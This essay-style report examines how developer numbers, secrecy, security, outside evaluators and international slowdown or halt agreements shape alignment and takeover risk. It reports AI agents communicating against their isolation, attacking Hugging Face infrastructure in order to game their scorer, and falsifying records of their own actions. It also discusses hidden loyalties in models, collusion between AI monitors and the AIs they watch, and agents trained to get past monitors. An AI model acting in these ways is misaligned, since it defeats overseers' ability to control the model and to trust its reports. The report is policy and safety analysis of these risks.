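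The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks separates three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when systems with compatible aims fail to act together, while conflict comes from incompatible aims. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as two pricing agents keeping prices high without being told to. Similar systems may find it easier to coordinate and avoid conflict, but this could also make collusion easier. Collusion is a particular problem for a developer that uses one AI to monitor another.

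The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of developers, since two developers form one pair and five form ten. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of a disastrous conflict, the chance of at least one such conflict would be 1% with two developers and almost 10% with five.

Human owners may create the conflict themselves. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers several groups that each control an AI that follows orders and can rapidly improve itself. One ruthless owner could order an attack while the others hoped for peace. The author later added that the first groups to control such AI would probably try to prevent others from getting it, even if trying was risky.

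### What open-weight models do to n

When a developer releases a model's weights, thousands of other groups may be able to modify and use the model. Suppose 1,000 groups adapt a powerful open-weight model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of making it dangerously misaligned. The chance that at least one does so is 63%. Because the groups start from the same model, many of their failures could share a cause, but a group can also add a new fault or deliberately remove a safeguard.

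Most of these attempts matter less for takeover if the model is well behind the frontier, as open-weight models usually have been, because the aligned systems defending against it would be more capable. But if attack is much easier than defence, even a weaker model could become dangerous, and its developer couldn't recall the copies. Whether a model can cause a catastrophe may therefore matter more than how far it trails the leader.

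Open-weight models can also help defenders. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face used one from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate the OpenAI breach and repair its systems, because it couldn't rely on an American model. A company that depends entirely on closed models can lose access to them when it most needs help.

American policy currently does little to address the extra attempts. Pardesi and Dey report that the Trump administration told developers it would leave open-weight models out of its planned voluntary safety tests. *AI 2040* includes a ban on open weights, although a reply defending the plan in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* says it would still work reasonably well without one. The same reply says that giving more companies in more countries access to frontier AI would protect against concentrated power. The plan therefore accepts more developers while trying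 to limit uncontrolled copies.

The plan also requires developers to publish their research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that this would include model designs and training methods as well as alignment techniques. Publication could make every developer safer, but a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* worried that people could use the published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. A model that was safe when it was released could then become unsafe even if its developer did nothing more.

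## Secrecy, security and outside checking

A developer can't recall a model once it has been stolen, just as it can't recall one it has published. To prevent theft, it can give fewer people access to the weights and tell outsiders less about how it trains its models. Both steps also keep out people who might notice that a model is misaligned. How a developer handles this conflict depends partly on whether a government controls the developer, since a government can enforce secrecy by law and spend more on security than most companies.

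### What a theft would cost

If a competitor steals the leading developer's weights, the developer loses the lead it meant to use for safety work. Stolen training methods do less immediate damage, because the thief still has to get chips and train a model, but the methods remain useful for later models.

Theft is a particular problem during a pause because the leader's best model stays the same for months. A thief has more time to steal it, and it is still the best model when stolen, whereas in ordinary development a stolen model is soon out of date. If the chance of theft were 5% a month, the leader would have a 26% chance of losing its lead during a six-month pause.

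In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should hold off criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should withstand most of those states' top-priority operations. For SL5, RAND recommended isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave them, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. These measures most restrict the kind of access that outside researchers need to study a model's internal workings.

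Outsiders know little about where companies stand on this scale. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, placed its fictional leading company at about SL2 in early 2026, still far from being able to defend against states. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, has said that security experts at major AI companies assume China has already got into their systems and could take what it wanted. His claim is second-hand, and both claims come from the same group.

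Some harder evidence came in summer 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relays OpenAI's account that its own AI agents compromised some of the company's infrastructure. The agents started inside the company's systems, so this was more like an attack by a disloyal employee than a foreign break-in. But a company at SL3 should be able to deal with disloyal employees, and stopping a determined state is much harder.

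### One target or several

Merging the companies would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more money for security than any one company, and probably access to the government's best protection. Forethought concludes that the project's weights would be harder to steal if nothing else changed. However, a single national project would be a more valuable target, so it would probably attract stronger attacks, and they might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more weak points than the separate companies had, because some risks grow with the number of employees and buildings.

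Whether a merger improves security depends on whether the thief wants any company's model or the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese agency has an independent 20% chance of stealing from each of five American companies, and would have a 30% chance of stealing from a merged project. The merger would cut the chance of at least one theft from 67% to 30%. But the agency mostly wants the best model, which only one company has, and the merger would raise the chance of losing that model from 20% to 30%.

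A criminal group might be satisfied with any of the five models, so having fewer targets helps more against criminals. This fits Forethought's conclusion that a merger is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading to weaker groups than to stop China from stealing them.

The government could also protect several companies without merging them, either by providing security itself or by setting a high standard that companies must meet to stay in business. With so much money at stake, the companies would have a strong reason to meet it. Forethought's best guess is that several Western projects could be secure enough. But its researchers say they aren't security experts, and they list security among the main ways their case against merging could be wrong.

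### The case against training AGI in secret

A developer might also protect itself by telling hardly anyone what it has built. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo predicts that AGI developers will do this by default, and that the secrecy will most likely lead to a misaligned system whose owners believe it is aligned. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

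He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability about 3–9 months after they first have it. He expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear that the public will turn against them, competitors will speed up and the government will shut them down. Secrecy will also become easier to maintain because AI will do much of the research, so fewer employees will need to know about it. A few dozen people will then have to work out whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to act on.

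Some of those decisions would be difficult even with plenty of time. For example, the safety staff might propose redesigning and retraining the system so that people could follow its reasoning. That would be slow and expensive, would make the system less capable, and might not work, while the current system seems to behave well. The people deciding would also be judging their own record, and would prefer to believe they hadn't already taken a huge risk.

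The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of alignment failure. Most failures leave people free to notice and fix the problem, but some lead the system to stop them from doing so. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects a hurried project to produce at least a few such failures, so he wants many more people looking for them.

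He used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race. He now thinks competitors will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that secrecy keeps information from the public more than from foreign governments. For example, Stalin knew about the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project was still keeping it secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how capable their internal models are and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, but he doesn't propose publishing the weights. Companies would also publish a safety case, which is a written argument that a system isn't endangering people, and let employees criticise it in public without approval. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research.

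That estimate probably overstates safety, because it doesn't account for how much the extra people can see. A researcher who can only send questions to a model can look for bad behaviour, but can't inspect the training data or watch what the model does inside the company. The claim about competitors is also doubtful for American companies, which probably know less about each other than China knows about them. Publishing capabilities could therefore make a close race between these companies more dangerous. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in the argument, and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

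### What classification would add

A company keeps secrets mostly through contracts and loyalty. A government-led project could also classify the work, so researchers would need a security clearance to see the model and could go to prison for describing it. Employees with serious concerns could legally tell fewer people. Kokotajlo expects a president who already knew about the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and every outside adviser would be another person who could leak.

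Such a project would have reason to stay small, because each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance that somebody leaks that year is 3% with 30 people and 26% with 300. With 10,000 people, a leak is almost certain.

Even if a project is secret, the government could give outside experts security clearances and let them in. Secret projects can check for catastrophic risks this way. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations and argued about them before concluding that the test was safe. In *AI 2027*, the outside researchers who expose the misaligned model also work inside a secret project.

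Alignment is harder to settle by calculation, though, so a small group could more easily persuade itself of the convenient answer. Experts with security clearances would help most if they disagreed with each other and with the project's managers, but a government may not choose such people when deciding whom to trust. It would also have to clear them early, because vetting can take months and a pause might not last much longer than that. Since the experts couldn't publish their findings, they would need someone outside the project to report to, such as a legislative committee.

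The leak calculation also makes admitting experts look riskier than it has to be, because it assumes everyone with access is equally dangerous. A researcher who can question a model in a secure room, but can't copy it, could reveal that the model exists and what is wrong with it. That would embarrass the government and might help a competitor, but it wouldn't give anyone the weights. The project could therefore admit hundreds of people to test the model while giving very few access to the weights.

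### Hidden loyalties

A small, secret group is also a problem if somebody in it is dishonest. A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its ordinary users. For example, the head of a project might want a model that writes good software for everyone but protects his position whenever a decision affects it. The model would be helpful and honest in ordinary tests, so to find the loyalty, testers would have to guess when it matters or find traces of it in the training data or the model's internal workings.

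Forethought thinks such loyalties would probably be easier to install undetected if there were only one project, because fewer independent groups would have the expertise to expose them. If each independent team that examines a model has a 20% chance of finding the loyalty, a single team will miss it 80% of the time, but five teams will all miss it only about 33% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the teams use the same tests. There is no benefit if the teams can't examine the model, so having several companies does little to expose a loyalty in a system that one of them uses only internally.

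Outside checks matter more for hidden loyalties than for accidental misalignment. Nearly everyone in a project has a reason to want to find accidental misalignment, but the person responsible for a hidden loyalty wants to conceal it and may be in charge of the tests.

Good security helps against some of these people. If a developer records every change to its training data and requires two people to approve each one, a single employee or foreign spy will struggle to insert anything. But the project's leaders could approve the change themselves and restrict who sees the records. Tighter security can therefore reduce the danger from junior staff while making it easier for leaders to hide what they have done.

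### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

The investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show how much outsiders can find out with limited access. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, investigated it and also brought in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. OpenAI used some of their work in its report, but they didn't see the report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

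Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behavior. The outsiders took no payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings. They said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

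They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the group was looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

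The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were in small, obvious tests, and the reasoning they saw was about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. They couldn't rule out subtler cases, which is worrying because outside checking relies on such records.

METR has separately listed what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, and The Decoder summarised the list. The table compares that list with what the outsiders had.

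| Access METR thinks investigators need | What they had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
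| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the internal model either. It originally planned for the outsiders to spend two days on site, and the first transcripts they received, about 285, came from a search for signs of intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much broader set. The outsiders traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They revised their findings substantially because of the extra visits, so a two-day investigation would have been less reliable.

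Even with six days, they depended on AI to read the transcripts. They spent about $400,000 worth of free credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took them some time to catch. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

The agreement also did not cover whether the attack was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. These questions matter more for alignment than exactly how the attack unfolded. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Wijk and colleagues' findings can't confirm or refute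 that claim.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A misaligned model could also tamper with its successor during internal use, or behave well because it recognised that it was being tested.

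Occasional checks inside companies can miss problems too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment period ended on 16 March. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a longer period. This partly resolves the conflict between security and checking, because outside evaluators can study the model without the weights leaving the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

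Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR is a more independent choice. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's by 15 October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence itself, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

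OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, with different terms for each.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and its monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
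| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

This is less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably deter employees with something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

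The agreement with METR is also narrower than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI acting voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of the September promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

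OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whichever account is right, colleagues may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators.

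*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a useful compromise on publication. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that evidence was missing.

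Delayed publication could still make the findings less useful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if AI research speeds up greatly, a delay of a few months could mean that people learn about a misaligned model only after it has helped build the next one. Publication also doesn't force a company to act, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect development decisions.

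Competition helped produce these arrangements, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. A merged project would have no domestic competitor to match, and if it were classified, the government would decide whether outsiders could publish anything. A merged project could still give evaluators much better access than OpenAI has, and a law could protect that access from the project's managers. But a government could require the same access at every company now, without a merger.

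## International projects and agreed slowdowns

States could jointly change the conditions for alignment by building advanced AI in one shared project, or by keeping the existing projects separate and limiting how fast each one goes. Only the shared project centralises development, since an agreed slowdown could leave as many companies at the frontier as before, or more.

The time a shared project has for alignment still depends on its lead over anyone outside it. In a slowdown that binds everybody, leads matter much less, and the time available depends on how long the agreement lasts and how quickly a secret project could catch up.

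### AI 2040's plan, step by step

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tells the story of an agreed slowdown. The United States and China make a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. The American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries act as the authors think they would. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance.

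The story begins in the late 2020s, when the US government sees that AI is close to automating its own development but fears that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. It proposes a deal to China, which accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and stop all new training runs while they negotiate, though customers can still use existing models.

The two governments then take control of compute. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments can order these firms to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records help to find the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go into licensed data centres, where each country can check what the other is doing. The monitoring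 technology would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Training resumes once research is open. Data centres that serve customers keep user activity private, but those that train models publish logs of everything they do. Companies still keep their models' weights to themselves, partly so that a secret project can't use them to speed up its research.

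Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep building AI, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. Because everyone can read the leaders' methods, other companies catch up, and by the mid-2030s several companies in several countries are near the frontier. Most other countries with large AI industries or a role in making chips join the plan within a year or two. Each country regulates its own companies, so no global regulator is needed. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

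In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then AI is about as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession, and it stays at that level for several years while the number of copies grows. The slowdown limits how capable AI is but hardly limits how much people use it, and the economy roughly doubles every year. Around 2040, once governments are very confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over actions such as launching nuclear weapons. The development of superintelligence starts soon afterwards.

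### What the added decade is for

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo divides the alignment work into stages. Researchers begin with control, which means preventing AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Several AI systems from different companies watch everything each AI does. Other teams train AI to get past the monitors, and every success shows the researchers what to fix. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for human-level AI, because human experts can still judge whether the AI behaved correctly. He doesn't expect it to work for superintelligence.

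With these controls in place, researchers can do ordinary science on models that are probably still misaligned. They change the training, see how the model changes, and try again. Competing companies know about much of this work but don't have time to finish it. For example, some programming tasks used in training are impossible to complete honestly, so training on them rewards cheating. With more time, developers could find and remove these tasks.

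Developers could also accept a much larger alignment tax. Today's models reason in text that people can read. A model that reasoned in long lists of numbers, which researchers call neuralese, might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. Kokotajlo supposes it could be five times as efficient. A company with a lead of a few months could hardly turn that down, but companies could agree to forgo it if a common ceiling applied to them all.

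He expects a couple of years of this work, with huge investment, to produce AI that is honest as far as anyone can tell. Nobody could prove that it would stay honest in situations that researchers hadn't tested, or that it would build honest successors. The AI would have to solve those problems itself. It might invent designs that people can prove things about, or each generation might build a slightly more trustworthy successor. If neither worked, the countries could leave the ceiling where it was.

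Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade alone, but he finds it plausible that they would need only a few years with the help of a billion honest, expert-level AI systems thinking 100 times as fast as people. The decade is therefore valuable mainly if researchers can make expert-level AI honest. He says people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misaligned AI, expect the plan to fail before then because decision-makers would approve AI that only seemed aligned. Extra years would help researchers improve their tests, but could also make people too confident in tests that a scheming model can pass.

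Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. That is about twice Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk in similar conditions, although they may be counting different events, and both numbers are guesses.

### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers the other approach, in which governments build AGI together. People who propose this often take the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought prefers Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Satellites were commercially and strategically important, as AGI would be, whereas the Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific.

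In William MacAskill's version, "Intelsat for AGI", the United States leads the project and runs it from day to day. Other member countries get real influence over a few decisions. For example, they might vote on whether to begin a dangerous training run but have no say in how engineers design the model. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits. MacAskill argues that the United States might accept such limited terms, and that they would still make a catastrophe much less likely than a purely American project would.

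How much an international project helps alignment depends on what its members can decide. It helps little if they vote only on how to divide the profits. But if they can stop a training run, a reckless American government would need to persuade them before going ahead.

The effect of an international project also depends on who joins. One paper in the series favours a coalition of democracies, which would leave China outside. The project would still be in a race with China, and pooling compute couldn't lengthen its lead much, because most of the compute it could pool is already American.

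Another paper argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and should promote useful ones such as forecasting. Companies could keep selling most kinds of AI, so they might resist the project less. The author isn't sure that developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. This might be hard because a model that writes excellent software is already partway to doing AI research.

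The series also contains a plan for a much shorter pause. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would stop frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time for alignment research, so the pause would help mainly if it led to a longer agreement. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to continue it.

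### An agreement to halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt rather than a slowdown. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the halt must be worldwide, with the United States and China leading it.

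The agreement sets limits on the number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a quarter of that used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. People could keep using existing models.

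Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, a cluster of 16 would need around 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and around five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule quite easily, but a banned run would take a much larger cluster.

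The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would end it only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. That might mean alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years, experts agreed on which methods would work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully.

A halt would give researchers more time than Plan A, but weaker AI to study and to help them. Scher and colleagues consider it a gamble to rely on more capable AI for alignment research, since AI good enough to help might itself be misaligned. AI Futures Project worries more that a halt would expire before anyone had solved alignment. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for about three decades, but the last one expired in 2026.

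*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that a halt is better if the deal would be stable and more capable AI would add little to safety research, while Plan A is better if the deal is likely to break down and more capable AI would be both safe and useful.

| | Plan A | Intelsat for AGI | Halt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Existing companies in several countries | One project led by the United States | Nobody above the training limit |
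| How fast | Up to a shared ceiling, with superintelligence in 2040 or later | As fast as the project decides | No advance in general AI, possibly for decades |
| Who can inspect | Governments inspect data centres, and anyone can read the research | Mainly the United States, with members involved in a few decisions | Member states' inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| What alignment gains | About ten years, expert-level AI to study and use, and many outside critics | Fewer competing projects, and perhaps partners who can object | More time before anyone builds dangerous AI |
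| What could break it | A collapse after years of building data centres, or a secret project | A race with countries outside, or an American government that ignores its partners | Efficient algorithms, countries that refuse to join, or fading political support |

### Algorithms that need little compute

Both Plan A and the halt depend on frontier AI needing thousands of specialised chips, which better algorithms could change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and fall below the level that inspectors monitor. A single discovery can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

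They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Plan A instead calls for publishing the research. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected strongly that researchers might find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and everyone would then have it. The reader wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and make spreading the results a serious crime.

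One reply was that Plan A does try to slow algorithms down. Progress comes mostly from additional compute, and the participating countries can ban companies from using an algorithm that seems too dangerous. Another reader claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute anyway. Kokotajlo was open to the stricter rules, but thought that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

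Secrecy would also create a new temptation, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The reader who wanted secrecy accepted that this would be very dangerous, and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay. This is probably the weakest point of both proposals, since inspectors can't check what researchers know the way they can count chips.

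### Secret projects

Plan A assumes that each country will cheat if it can. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. It expects such a project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and a roughly 10% chance of secretly reaching expert-level AI before 2040.

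The secret project's 30-fold disadvantage might not last. If the algorithms available to it kept improving threefold a year, it would need about three years to match what the leading companies could train before the deal. The 10% estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the countries limit algorithmic progress.

Kokotajlo responds to the concern that a small secret project could succeed quickly. If such a project could build superintelligence in two years, he says, the leading companies could do it in a few months with their much larger data centres, so the present situation is even more dangerous than the deal. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to an open race, but it doesn't show that the deal would work. If a secret project could succeed that quickly, the countries would probably need the research ban as well.

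Even honest governments might fail to convince each other. Smugglers have taken many American chips into China, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If it wanted a deal, it couldn't prove that the missing chips weren't in a secret data centre. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should therefore enforce its export controls properly or drop them.

Inspectors can also miss violations at declared sites. If they came once a month, a company could do forbidden research between visits. It could also describe dangerous training as alignment research, and an inspector might not notice the difference. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their logs continuously so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent experts can check them. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips, because remote checks are at an early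 stage and owners could probably get round them.

### A collapse followed by a faster race

The authors think Plan A is much more likely to collapse than to lose to a secret project. They estimate about a 50% chance that the deal ends or becomes much weaker by 2040. By then, the countries would have far more chips than when they signed it, and could use them to race.

Tom Davidson calculates the effect in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast:

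speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

A collapse in 2033 would come after two tenfold increases in compute, making the explosion 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 the same explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. The 2040 estimate is much less reliable because it extends a rough rule to a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But even two weeks would leave almost no time for alignment work, and more companies and countries would be able to start such an explosion.

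Whether this makes the deal a bad idea depends on how dangerous the world is without it. The deal lowers the risk of takeover if:

chance of collapse < (risk without a deal − risk if the deal holds) / (risk after a collapse − risk if the deal holds)

In an invented example, someone puts these risks at 40% without a deal, 5% if it holds and 60% if it collapses. For them, the deal is worth making if the chance of collapse is below 64%. A more optimistic person, who puts the risks at 10%, 5% and 40%, should accept it only if that chance is below 14%. The authors' figure of 50% falls between these thresholds, although it includes cases where the deal weakens without a race.

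Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, or in other countries that agree to host them. If the deal ends, each side can seize the other's data centres, but the owners would presumably destroy their chips first. The chips could also require a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Both countries would then return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

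Davidson doubts that this would happen in time. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. A country might also decide not to respond. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation discourages the first attack in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage China from punishing the cheat. To prevent a cheat from quickly rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would by then make up much of the economy.

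Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be costly, so that nobody threatens it over something like a tariff. Davidson has a different worry, that nobody would carry it out when it was needed, and suggests letting highly reliable AI decide without human approval. But the countries would then have to trust AI with military force, perhaps before they had solved alignment.

Davidson leans towards a different kind of slowdown, in which countries stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. They could add compute later if they needed it, whereas persuading them to destroy existing compute would be very hard. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Developers might also have to use smaller models with unreadable reasoning, which are harder to align. He isn't sure which kind of slowdown is safer.

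The halt agreement has a milder form of the problem. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let countries keep their chips, so a country that left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but far fewer governments would probably sign.

### Who would hold the power

An agreement can prevent AI takeover and still give a few people too much control. Under the halt, governments would track chips and monitor researchers, and the council in charge would at first include only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

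A shared project carries a more direct risk. Forethought's series warns that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone choosing this. It recommends that the partners call their arrangements temporary from the start, share major benefits with other countries and credibly reassure them about their sovereignty. Such promises would be hard to enforce against a project with much stronger AI than anyone else's.

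Plan A spreads AI among many companies and countries and lets the public see what values developers train into it, which should make hidden loyalties much harder to install. But someone still has to decide what to forbid. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan details how countries would watch and threaten each other but has almost no procedure for making decisions. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan as saying that countries will look at each other's research and, if they dislike something, "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it".

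Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact even though their governments distrusted each other. The comparison makes cooperation between rivals seem possible, though perhaps not for long, since that alliance ended soon after the common enemy was defeated.

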